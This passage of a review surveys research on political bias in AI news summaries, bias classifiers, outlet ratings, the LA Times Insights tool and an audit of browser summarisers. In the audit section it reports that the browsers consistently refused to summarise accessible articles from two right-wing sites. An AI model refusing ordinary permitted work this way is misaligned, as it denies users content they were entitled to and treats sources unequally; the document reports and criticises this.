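The classifier that labels content as left or right is more suspect than the models' sizes. In a further test, Huang and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. All 13 models produced summaries that were more than a third right-leaning, and for 10 models right-leaning content outweighed left-leaning content. Centrist content made up only 4% to 22%. This is the opposite of the Democratic lean that Vijay and colleagues found. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of *Left, Right, or Center?*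 (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which scored nine models' summaries with a different evaluator and found that they clustered in the centre.

The studies used different models and articles, but the measuring tools probably explain much of the disagreement. The classifier's publisher, bucketresearch, credits *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a collection of whole articles labelled left, centre or right. Huang and colleagues used the classifier on single sentences, which contain much less information. A sentence such as "The court ruled on Thursday" has no political leaning, but the classifier must still assign it a label.

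Ratio Fairness also compares two kinds of label. Huang and colleagues label the original articles by their outlet's AllSides rating, but label the summary with the classifier. If the classifier labels a news agency's report as right-leaning, even a word-for-word copy of that report would score as a distortion. Scoring the original articles with the same classifier would show how much of the apparent slant comes from the classifier itself.

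### Asking for fairness

Huang and colleagues tried four ways of asking a model for fair summaries. In one prompt, they told it to avoid political bias and separate facts from opinions. In another, they told it that it was an unbiased assistant. In a structured prompt, they listed the steps: identify the different sides, say so when an article is one-sided, and add no opinions. In the last, they gave each outlet's name and political leaning and asked for proportional treatment.

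The structured prompt gave the most consistent improvement. The other prompts helped only some models on some measures. None of them improved Entity Sentiment Similarity much, so asking a model to be fair did not stop it from changing how favourably the articles portrayed people. The prompts also reduced Entity Coverage in all three model families, so a tool that sounds more balanced may leave out more of the people involved.

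Telling the model the outlets' leanings produced the most neutral tone but seemed to make the summaries worse. Huang and colleagues measured quality partly with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with its sources. With the articles in random order, the score fell by exactly 0.038 for each of seven models. Results from different models should vary more than that, so somebody should check these figures before developers rely on them.

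The researchers also used each family's largest model as an LLM grader, a language model that scores other models' output, to choose the fairest summary from its own family. This narrowed the gap between left, centre and right for Llama, changed little for Qwen and made Gemma worse on most measures. Putting the left, centre or right article first made no significant difference in any of 195 statistical tests, so a search tool that lists a left-leaning paper first may not slant its summary by doing so.

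### Do models frame more than journalists?

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared how often people and 27 models framed the news in summaries of BBC articles. The model summaries came from two earlier studies. The human summaries came from XSum, described in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). Each is the article's introductory sentence, usually written by the journalist who wrote the rest.

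An LLM jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) classified whether each summary was framed to convey a particular view. The researchers used OpenAI's models because the GPT-4 family had detected framing best in an earlier study by Pastorino and colleagues.

Large general-purpose models such as GPT, LLaMA and Claude framed the news more often than the journalists did, while older and smaller models such as T5 and BART often framed it less. Both people and models framed political news most often. Models with further training on XSum had significantly lower framing rates than those without it, by 8 to 19 percentage points. These models had learned to imitate the kind of BBC sentence used as the human standard, so their lower rates may partly reflect the BBC's house style.

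The higher framing rates for large models do not show that they favour the left or the right, because a model that framed half its stories for one party and half for the other would have a high rate and no overall lean. Under this measure, a summary is neutral only if it conveys no particular view, which is a demanding standard for a single sentence that has to leave out nearly everything.

The jury's judgments are also open to question. In one example, the journalist wrote that tagging basking sharks had given scientists "valuable insights" into their behaviour, while GPT-3 wrote only that several sharks in Scottish waters had been tagged. Pastorino and Moosavi count GPT-3's sentence as framed, because it makes tagging sound potentially dangerous for the sharks, and the journalist's as unframed. Many readers would say the reverse, since "valuable" is the only word of praise or blame in either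 sentence. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also on the jury and among the models tested.

Length may explain some of the difference between people and models. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, although the correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19). The journalists wrote only one sentence each, so they had less room for framing.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares each summary with its source to see whether the model changed the framing, which a comparison with journalists can't show. In tests on media interviews and Amazon product reviews, most models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. Comparison with the source is more useful for a browser tool that summarises the page a reader has open.

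### Training a model to be neutral

Developers can also build a standard of neutrality into training. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents NeutraSum, a summariser built on BART, an older and much smaller model than those in current chatbots. Its developers trained it on sets of three articles about the same event, one each from the left, centre and right, with a summary by AllSides' editors. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected these sets from the AllSides website for *NeuS*.

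NeutraSum is trained to make three equally weighted numbers, called losses, as small as possible. The first, an ordinary summarising loss, falls as the model's words get closer to those of AllSides' editors. The other two concern neutrality. To calculate them, the software turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers, which it uses to measure how similar any two texts are on a scale from −1 to 1.

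The equal-distance loss compares the summary with left-leaning and right-leaning articles:

equal-distance loss = |similarity to left − similarity to right|

The loss is the difference between a summary's similarity to left-leaning articles and its similarity to right-leaning ones. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.2, and equal similarities give zero. This is a midpoint standard, like the one Vijay and colleagues used. The loss can't ensure neutrality by itself, because an irrelevant text would also score zero if it were equally unlike both sets of articles. The partisan articles also come from a separate collection and need not cover the event being summarised. A summary of a court case could therefore look right-leaning just because the right-leaning articles in that round of training were about courts.

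The contrastive loss pulls the summary toward the AllSides editors' version and pushes it away from the partisan articles:

contrastive loss = −log[E ÷ (E + L + R)]

E grows with the summary's similarity to the editors' version, L with its similarity to the left-leaning articles, and R with its similarity to the right-leaning articles. If all three are equal, the fraction is one third and the loss is about 1.1. The loss falls as E grows or as L and R shrink.

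Liu and colleagues tested NeutraSum's summaries by having a language model pick out the words that expressed an attitude, then looking up those words in a dictionary of emotional ratings. On arousal, which measures intensity, the original articles scored 2.44, the best earlier system 1.75, NeutraSum 1.72 and AllSides' own summaries 1.48. On valence, which measures how positive or negative words are, NeutraSum scored 2.88, slightly better than the best earlier system's 2.89. Liu and colleagues say NeutraSum "successfully erases" partisan emotion, but ordinary summarisers also achieve most of the reduction.

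They also gave the model the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social issues, but acknowledge that it measures a model's general leanings and not the slant of any particular summary. The results were unstable. When they changed the weights of the three losses from a third each to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the model's social score went from 2.41, on the authoritarian side, to −3.74, on the libertarian side.

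A calm tone does not guarantee accuracy, as one of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows. A court had left a Texas abortion ban in place, and NeutraSum ended its summary by reporting that supporters thought the law necessary for women's health, while "opponents say it does not go far enough". Opponents of the ban thought it went much too far. The sentence covers both sides, and Liu and colleagues present it as fair, but none of their measures detected that it reverses the opponents' position.

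NeutraSum's standard of neutrality comes largely from AllSides, which rated the outlets, grouped the articles and wrote the summaries that the model imitates. Lee and colleagues also treat AllSides' summaries as the neutral target, though they note that even "center" outlets are not free of bias. Their measure of framing ignores any word that appears in the target. If AllSides calls a protest a riot, a model can do the same without penalty, but it would be penalised for using an equally emotional word that is not in AllSides' summary.

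Lee and colleagues checked their measure against people's judgments of which summary in a pair was more biased. Across 50 pairs, it agreed with the majority of annotators 80% of the time. They chose annotators from outside the US who considered themselves unbiased toward American parties. This reduces partisanship in the judgments, but it means nobody asked Democrats or Republicans whether the summaries were fair to them.

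### Passing one test and failing another

These tests can give opposite results for the same summary. For example, two left-leaning papers might support a rent freeze while one right-leaning paper opposes it and a news agency reports the council's debate. The table gives the likely results for three summaries of this coverage. The faithful summary keeps the papers' proportions of support and opposition, along with their angry words. The balanced summary gives left, centre and right a third of the space each, in calm language. The bland summary reads "Councillors discussed housing".

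| Test | Faithful | Balanced | Bland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally far from each party's version (Vijay and colleagues) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Neutral tone (Huang and colleagues) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Equal shares for left, centre and right (Huang and colleagues) | Fails | Passes | Fails, because it is all centre |
| Same proportions as the sources (Huang and colleagues) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
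| Same attitudes as the sources (Huang and colleagues) | Passes | Fails | Names nobody, so has no score |
| No particular view (Pastorino and Moosavi) | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| Unemotional wording (Liu and colleagues) | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The bland summary passes four of the seven tests even though it gives readers almost no information. Any score for neutral language therefore needs to be paired with a score for content, as in FairNews. The faithful summary fails five, but readers would want that fidelity in a summary of a single opinion column. For a merged account of a dispute about values, equal or proportional space is more relevant, provided the summary states each side's view correctly.

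*Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) is closer to that last requirement than any test in the table. Models summarised the left's and the right's views of a subject separately, and the researchers checked whether each summary covered the main points and correctly reported whether that side was for or against. A similar check could have caught NeutraSum's mistake about the Texas law.

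### From the laboratory to products

A laboratory score describes a model under one set of conditions, and a news product changes those conditions. The researchers in these studies supplied the articles, whereas a chatbot with web search picks its own. If the search returns three newspapers from the same side, a summary that draws on them equally will still mislead readers. Products also add standing instructions, which can change a summary's balance, as the FairNews prompts did. FairNews summaries were typically 250 to 400 words long, so a 60-word search answer would have to leave out far more.

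Most of the models tested were also small, old or both. Vijay and colleagues left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because of the scale of their experiment, and Huang and colleagues tested only open models because of their budget. All four main studies used English-language news, three of them about the US. We can't infer from these studies' scores which way today's leading products lean, so researchers have to test the products themselves, as Xia and colleagues did with AI browsers.

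## Labelling articles and outlets as left, centre or right

Several of the laboratory tests rely on AllSides' judgments. Huang and colleagues used its ratings to sort outlets into left, centre and right, and Liu and colleagues trained a summariser to imitate its editors. Classifiers depend on such judgments even more, because there is no source text to check a label against. Researchers who call a classifier accurate usually mean that its labels match a rating company's.

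### How AllSides rates an outlet

AllSides gives each outlet a number from −6 (furthest left) to +6 (furthest right). "Center" runs from −0.99 to +0.99, "Lean Left" and "Lean Right" extend to 2.99 on either side, and anything further out is "Left" or "Right". According to AllSides, the ratings reflect "the average judgment of all Americans".

Editorial review is one of AllSides' two main methods. Six to nine trained reviewers from the left, centre and right examine an outlet's homepage, headlines, photographs and articles, sometimes going back six months. They look for signs of bias such as spin, sensationalism and the choice of stories, and discuss what they find. Each reviewer then rates the outlet's bias with a number, and AllSides takes a weighted average. The panel can override the average only if everyone present agrees on the new number.

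In a blind survey, AllSides asks members of the public to rate an outlet's headlines and articles with the branding removed. It averages the ratings within each of five groups, ranging from people who call themselves left to people who call themselves right, then averages the five results. AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire* (2025) reports that 420 participants gave the cable channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, an average rating of −5.08.

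Some AllSides ratings are based on much less evidence than others. A single reviewer can set an outlet's first rating, and AllSides publishes a confidence level so that readers can tell how well supported a rating is. Website visitors can also vote on a rating, but their votes only prompt AllSides to review it again.

An average can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose people on the left give an outlet +1, people in the centre give it −2, and people on the right give it −5. The average is −2, so the label is "Lean Left", although the left thinks the outlet leans right and the right thinks it is far to the left. The average also depends on the public's own politics. If Americans became more conservative, an outlet that changed nothing would probably be rated further left. "Center" therefore describes how Americans see an outlet at a given time, not whether it is fair.

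In February 2026 AllSides announced a faster method, in which six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and seven full articles. It first tested the method on The Bulwark, an outlet founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump. This one review moved The Bulwark from Lean Right to Left, at −3.57 (AllSides, 2026), a shift of at least 4.57 points on a 12-point scale.

Some of the reviewers' evidence was about Trump himself rather than policy, such as an article that said he had been dozing off at cabinet meetings. A conservative who thinks Trump is unfit for office could write that, so the review seems to have treated hostility toward one Republican as a left-wing slant. AllSides could reply that many Americans see hostility to Trump as left-wing, and that its job is to measure that perception. But a reader who sees The Bulwark labelled "Left" may wrongly assume that it supports higher taxes.

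### A rival method

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a rating website that researchers also use widely, relies more on the positions an outlet takes. Media Bias/Fact Check scores four things from −10 to +10 and combines them:

score = 0.35 × economic views + 0.35 × social views + 0.15 × balance of news reporting + 0.15 × editorial bias

Suppose a magazine strongly supports free markets (+8) and equally strongly supports abortion rights and same-sex marriage (−8), and scores 0 on the other two. Its total is 0, the same as that of a cautious newspaper that scores 0 on all four, though the two publications have very little in common. The total also depends on the weights. If economics counted for 50% and social views for 20%, the magazine would score +2.4.

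AllSides measures how the public sees an outlet, while MBFC compares the outlet with definitions its own staff chose, so neither company is making a mistake here. But a product that prints "centre" beside an outlet's name rarely has room to show which method the label is based on.

### Learning the raters' centre

Developers often train classifiers on articles that AllSides has labelled. The best-known collection, by Baly and colleagues, contains 34,737 articles. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) points out that about 97% of the article labels match the outlet's label. A classifier could therefore score very well by learning to recognise each outlet's house style. If it correctly labelled a balanced article from a left-leaning outlet as centre, that would usually count as an error.

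Wang and colleagues built a newer collection in which every article inherits its outlet's label. To check these labels, two trained researchers independently labelled 60 short extracts. One matched the outlet labels 90% of the time and the other 82%, and both chose "centre" more often than AllSides had. Most disagreements were about whether an article was biased, and very few were about which way it leaned.

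In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026), training GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on AllSides' labels raised its macro-F1 score from 50 to 72 out of 100. Macro-F1 penalises a classifier both for missing articles that deserve a label and for giving the label to articles that don't. The trained model was better at predicting AllSides' labels, but whether it was better at detecting bias depends on whether those labels are accurate.

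Chatterjee also estimated how much a favourable tone toward Trump moved an article's label, counting the distance from left to centre, or from centre to right, as 1. Going from fairly unfavourable to fairly favourable coverage moved AllSides' own labels about 0.14 to the right, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. It moved the untrained model's labels by 0.26 and the trained model's by 0.16. Training therefore brought the weight the model gives to Trump's treatment roughly into line with the weight AllSides' experts give it. The review of The Bulwark suggests the experts might give it too much weight, in which case the trained model does too.

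Models can also pick up the raters' views without any special training. *LLMs left, right, and center*, a 2024 study, asked GPT-4 to label outlets from their web addresses alone and compared the answers with MBFC's. GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned about each outlet, which may have included MBFC's rating. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, searched models' explanations for the names of rating organisations. GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, named at least one of the study's data sources in 1.8% of its explanations, a figure that doesn't show how often it relied on them without naming them. A model's agreement with a rating company may therefore not be independent of that company's ratings.

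### Nine models and one judge

Kennedy and colleagues tested whether newer models could reproduce AllSides' labels without training on them. They gave nine models 12,000 articles, a third from each category, with a few labelled examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, matching 48.0% of the labels, and GPT-5 matched 47.5%. Ministral 3 matched 33.5%, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

The commercial models all labelled too many articles centrist. Claude and GPT-5 did better than the others largely because they used the labels "left" and "right" more often. Overusing the centrist label is a serious fault in a classifier, since it presents partisan articles to readers as balanced. But it may partly reflect a disagreement about how slanted an article must be to count as left or right, like the one between AllSides and Wang's two researchers.

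In a second test, the models wrote four summaries of each of 1,000 articles: one faithful to the article, one from the centre, one from the left and one from the right. Each summary was about 100 tokens long (somewhat fewer than 100 words). Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then labelled every summary. The table shows how often its label matched the intended one for six of the nine models. For faithful summaries, the intended label was the original article's.

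| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8% | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

When a summary missed its target, Gemini nearly always labelled it centrist rather than placing it on the opposite side. All the models were better at writing from the left than from the right, though the gap was fairly small for Grok.

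The faithful summaries probably scored badly mostly because of the judge, Gemini. Kennedy and colleagues report the chance-corrected agreement between Gemini's labels for the original articles and AllSides' labels, which implies that the two matched about 47% of the time. Even a model that copied out each article in full would therefore have failed more than half the time. The models scored 41% to 44%, only slightly below the 47% that full copies would have scored.

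Gemini was also one of the models that overused "centre", so it may have missed a mild slant that a summary had kept. It judged its own summaries too. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this one evaluator. The differences between models are more reliable, because Gemini judged them all in the same way and judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Grok and Qwen.

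Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes most models cautious about sounding partisan, and that Grok's developer is less worried about this. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Qwen and the other open models that struggled most were also small (8 to 14 billion parameters) and may just be worse at following instructions.

### Leaning and reliability

An outlet's political leaning is different from its reliability. A newspaper can be openly conservative and careful with facts, or centrist and sloppy. NewsGuard's journalists score outlets from 0 to 100 for reliability. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, a 2025 study, uses those scores but takes outlets' leanings from a separate dataset based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Ad Fontes Media rates both leaning and reliability, according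 to its *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*. AllSides' chart shows only political leaning, and an expert interviewed by Poynter (2021) said readers would learn more from the quality of an outlet's reporting, writing and editing.

AI models tend to confuse an outlet's political leaning with its credibility. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, later updated with models from 2024), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of 7,523 news websites from their web addresses alone. They then compared the models' ratings with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's.

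Yang and Menczer compared the ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the outlets in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The models agreed closely with one another (0.79 on average) but only moderately with the experts (0.50). Yang and Menczer think the models may be summarising descriptions of each outlet in their training data, and much of that data is probably the same for all of them. If so, agreement among nine models about a newspaper is closer to one independent opinion than to nine.

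The larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while the smaller ones tended to guess. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating from each model's for 2,683 outlets whose leaning in American politics was known. Seven of the nine models overrated left-leaning outlets compared with right-leaning ones. The researchers then added a sentence to the instructions telling each model that it identified as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. All nine models favoured right-leaning outlets when given the Republican identity, and eight favoured left-leaning outlets when given the Democratic one. With the Independent identity, five models had no significant bias and four still favoured left-leaning outlets. The models' ratings were also closer to the experts'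 with this identity than with either of the others or with none.

It is worrying that one sentence can do this, because a company could add it without telling users, and a chatbot that remembers a user's politics might behave as if somebody had. But the same experiment shows that a developer can reduce the bias easily. Averaging the Democratic and Republican ratings also usually came closer to the experts' ratings than either set did alone. However, "unbiased" here means sharing the experts' biases, and the experts rated left-leaning outlets higher on average.

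In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the text of 2,302 news outlets' homepages. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini wrongly called 33% of them unreliable. All three made this mistake much more often with right-leaning outlets than with left-leaning or centrist ones.

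That error rate would be a big problem in a product. Suppose a search returns articles from 100 outlets, 90 of them reliable. GPT-4o mini would put warnings on about 30 of the reliable outlets and at most 10 of the unreliable ones, so at least three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong, and right-leaning outlets would get a disproportionate share.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared three open models' ratings of 27 American outlets with MBFC's ratings and with a YouGov survey of how much people trust each outlet. The models' credibility ratings correlated strongly with MBFC's (0.80 to 0.84), weakly with Democrats' trust (0.36 to 0.44), and not at all or slightly negatively with Republicans' trust (−0.01 to −0.24). With so few outlets, the weaker correlations could be due to chance.

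MBFC's own ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with Democrats' trust and −0.47 with Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that models may look left-leaning in this kind of test because they follow the experts, not because they have a political preference. The correlations don't show whether Republicans trust unreliable outlets or the experts underrate outlets that Republicans have good reason to trust. Somebody would have to check the outlets' stories to find out.

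### The Los Angeles Times and Insights

On 3 March 2025, the Los Angeles Times began to put AI labels on its own writers' work. Its owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, announced in *A letter to readers* (Soon-Shiong, 2025) that the paper would mark opinion columns, reviews, news commentary and any other article written from a point of view as "Voices". Some Voices articles would also get a feature called Insights, which labelled the article's politics, summarised its ideas and listed different views on the topic.

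Particle, a start-up founded by former Twitter engineers, supplied the five labels: Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right and Right. The AI search company Perplexity supplied the system that identified an article's ideas and linked to other sources. TheWrap's *LA Times Embraces AI to Give ‘Political Rating’ Bias Meter* reported at the launch that no journalist checked any of this before publication.

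The LA Times removed its AI tool, Insights, from a column by Gustavo Arellano one day after the tool's launch, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. The column was about the 100th anniversary of the removal of Ku Klux Klan members from the city council in Anaheim, near Los Angeles. Under "different views on the topic", Insights added a note that some local histories present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". It also listed the claim that critics thought the focus on the Klan distracted from Anaheim's modern identity as a diverse city. The paper removed Insights from the column after a New York Times reporter, Ryan Mac, drew attention to the note.

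Many news reports left out the note's last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat". With those words, the sentence can be read as criticism of the local histories. Arellano pointed out the omission. Hector Becerra, the paper's managing editor, said that the note hadn't defended the Klan but its backward phrasing had led people to misread it.

Becerra has a point about the coverage, but the note was still bad. Arellano thought the Klan was a stain on the city, and the note's heading led readers to expect views that differed from his. A tool that must find another side to every column will sometimes produce false balance. An editor would probably have cut the note, or at least rewritten it to make its meaning clear.

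Soon-Shiong defended the project as a way to bring in more voices, telling the Associated Press that presenting only one side would create "an echo chamber" (Deseret News, 2025). Mariel Garza, who used to run the paper's editorials, thought the labels might offend writers, who would object to such simple categories. She called the idea of a bias meter "kind of an insult to intelligence". The journalists' union doubted that analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would increase trust in the media, and said the money would have been better spent on reporters, according to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day*. Paul Thornton, a former letters editor, also wanted the paper to hire more journalists.

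John Gable, the chief executive of AllSides, called Insights a step in the right direction, but argued that bias in news matters more than bias in opinion pieces and that AI shouldn't rate articles without human help. AllSides checked 33 of the labelled articles and judged more than a third to be further left than their labels. It has a commercial interest because it sells its own AI-assisted bias checker. It also discloses that it advised the Los Angeles Times from November 2024 to February 2025, though Insights does not use its technology.

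Gable took the result as evidence that AI leans left. But the drift toward the centre that Kennedy and colleagues found would produce the same result at a newspaper with a mostly left-leaning opinion section, because the classifier would rate most of the articles as further right than they are. Someone would need to check its labels for conservative columns to tell the two explanations apart. If it also rated those as more centrist than they are, the fault would be caution rather than a preference for the left.

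People often confuse Insights with the "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong had talked about, partly because early headlines used that name for the new labels. The paper never launched the meter, which would have resembled the ones on AllSides' website. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* reports that Becerra said at a staff meeting in April 2025, "Thank God there is no real bias meter". Insights stayed on other opinion pieces and did not extend to news stories. In July 2026 the paper's page *L.A. Times Insights* still described the feature as running.

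### Is a label worth having?

Labels can help readers. Someone who arrives at an unfamiliar site from a search engine may not know that a campaign group runs it, and some partisan sites pose as local newspapers. A short warning takes a second to read, whereas checking a site properly may take half an hour. Labels can also show readers that all the articles they have seen come from one side.

Readers may trust a label more than they should. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, 124 Americans each classified three news extracts as left, centre or right, then saw GPT-4's label with an explanation and answered again. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label matched the one from AllSides. People who saw a detailed explanation had about three times the odds of changing their answer as people who saw a one-sentence explanation. The experiment didn't test labels without explanations,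 so it can't show whether the label or the explanation persuaded people. The results suggest that adding reasons to a label won't necessarily make readers more careful.

A single line from left to right also leaves out much of politics. The German survey used by Wenzel Neves and colleagues sorted people into seven camps, three of them defined by their attitude to the mainstream media. MBFC places German outlets on a scale designed mainly for the United States and its two large parties. Wenzel Neves and colleagues warn that this may mislead, since Germany has several parties and its own idea of left and right. Reliability ratings have a similar limitation. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models judge news brands, describes MBFC as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats agreement with it as agreement with "one professional standard".

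The most serious harm a label can do is to discredit a true report, such as a right-leaning newspaper's story about forecast job losses from a wage law. Even an accurate label can leave the reader worse informed. A link to the official forecast would be much more useful, because the reader could check the claim itself.

The harm a label does depends on how the product uses it. If a tool uses outlet ratings to check that its sources don't all come from one political side, a few wrong ratings will make the selection slightly worse. If it uses them to hide outlets, a wrong rating can remove true reports without the reader knowing. Errors also matter more when people use outlet labels to accuse someone of bias, as in the complaint that Apple News favours left-leaning outlets.

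For most readers, a warning about reliability is more useful than a label for leaning, if it gives a reason they can check. A site can answer a specific claim, such as "This site has not corrected a false report about a death", much more easily than it can dispute the word "unreliable". A model that has seen only a homepage or a web address should not apply that word on its own judgment. If a product shows an outlet's leaning, it should say who made that judgment and when, as in "AllSides rated this outlet Left in December 2025".

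For single articles, a description usually works better than a label. The Media Bias Detector's *Methodology*, from a project at the University of Pennsylvania, defines bias as "preferential selection of stories, facts, people, events, or viewpoints". A tool using this approach could tell readers that an article about the wage law quotes three supporters and one opponent, and leaves out the forecast of job losses. Readers could check that against the article without having to agree on where the centre is.

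## Audits of AI news tools in public use

In an audit, researchers test a finished product as the public uses it, with the company's own instructions, search system and default settings in place. They usually can't see those settings, so an audit is better at showing what a tool does than why. Some auditors have checked what happens to an article when a browser summarises it, and others have looked at which sources a chatbot picks when asked about the news.

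### Three browsers and 13,777 articles

Xia and colleagues studied browser summaries in far more detail than anyone had before. They chose 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings with cut-offs at −3.5 and +3.5. CNN, NBC News and the Guardian, each with a score of −3.6, only just counted as left-leaning. The researchers sampled 1,000 political articles from each outlet, published between January 2024 and June 2025.

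In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in Chrome, Edge and Comet and saved the summary produced by the browser's default function. It began a new conversation every time so that one article couldn't influence the summary of the next. The researchers kept only the articles that all three browsers had summarised, and dropped very short ones and pages that were purely video or audio. That left 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries.

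The audit was also meant to include Breitbart, a strongly right-wing site, and the financial blog ZeroHedge. The browsers consistently refused to summarise articles from either site, even though the articles were accessible, and the audit doesn't establish why. A refusal is a much bigger difference in treatment than a change of tone, and the percentages below don't account for these refusals.

### How the researchers scored the summaries

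To measure accuracy, GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. It labelled a sentence "supported" only if the article backed every fact in it, "contradicted" if the article conflicted with any of them, and "unverifiable" if the article did neither. A true sentence can therefore be labelled unverifiable. A summary's accuracy is the percentage of its sentences labelled supported.

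GPT-5.2 scored both the articles and the summaries for slant and for stance toward each party.

Xia and colleagues checked both graders against human annotators. GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. They checked GPT-5.2's labels for slant and stance on a much smaller sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. It agreed with a human annotator on 80% of the labels for slant, 92% for stance toward Democrats and 82% for stance toward Republicans. Two human annotators agreed with each other about as often (79%, 93% and 86%). But the audit's most disputed finding depends on the labels for stance toward Republicans, and nearly one in five of those differed from the annotator's.

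### How accurate the summaries were

On average, the source article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%), followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). The outlet's politics made almost no difference. Within each browser, the averages for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets were less than 1.5 percentage points apart.

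An annotator reviewed the 163 faulty sentences in the hand-checked sample and found invented claims in only nine. The most common fault, in 51 sentences, was attributing something to the wrong person or group. One article reported a rights advocate's prediction that about 200 immigration agents would begin pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago, but a summary attributed these details to "rights advocates and local officials". Xia and colleagues describe most of the inaccuracies as relatively minor, but this one is not minor in contested news, because it makes an advocate's prediction look as if officials had confirmed it.

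### Which articles became milder

The browsers often toned down partisan articles and rarely made neutral ones partisan. This table shows how many articles of each kind GPT-5.2 identified, and how often the summary was more neutral than the article:

| Article | Number | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 28.3% | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 33.3% | 53% | 28% | 19% |
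| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |

Chrome and Comet softened left-leaning and right-leaning articles about equally often. Edge softened right-leaning ones much more.

These averages also hide differences between topics. On immigration, the browsers softened 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones, but on Israel and the Middle East they softened 33% of right-leaning articles and 45% of left-leaning ones. A company could therefore report a small overall bias for a tool that treats the two sides very differently on particular issues.

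About 95% of ideologically neutral articles got neutral summaries. When a browser added a slant, the slant usually matched the outlet's. For example, 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets got right-leaning summaries and only 1% got left-leaning ones. The outlet's name may have influenced the model, or the articles may have had a slight slant that became more obvious in the summaries.

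### Why criticism of Republicans survived

The two figures for Democrats are nearly equal, but the browsers softened praise of Republicans almost twice as often as criticism of them. Xia and colleagues think differences between the articles may explain this. They read 20 articles alongside the 60 summaries and found that praise for a party often consisted of upbeat framing or one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily omit, while criticism was often the substance of the article. Criticism of Republicans also tended to be an article's only subject, whereas criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans. Across the whole collection, 27% of articles hostile to Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, while 14% of articles hostile to Republicans were also favourable to Democrats.

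The results for Chrome and Comet fit this explanation fairly well. Both softened praise of Republicans about as often as praise of Democrats (40% and 38% in Chrome, 31% and 30% in Comet). But criticism of Republicans survived unusually often in both browsers, as we would expect if that criticism was usually the main point of the article.

However, the overlap between praise and criticism is too small to explain the whole difference. Suppose the browsers treated both parties identically, but softened criticism more often in articles that also praised the other party. To produce the observed averages of 33.3% and 22.6%, they would have had to soften criticism in about 93% of these mixed articles and 11% of the rest. No browser softened criticism in close to 93% of any group in the table. Criticism can be a side theme without any praise of the other party, so the explanation may still be right,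 but 20 articles are too few to establish it.

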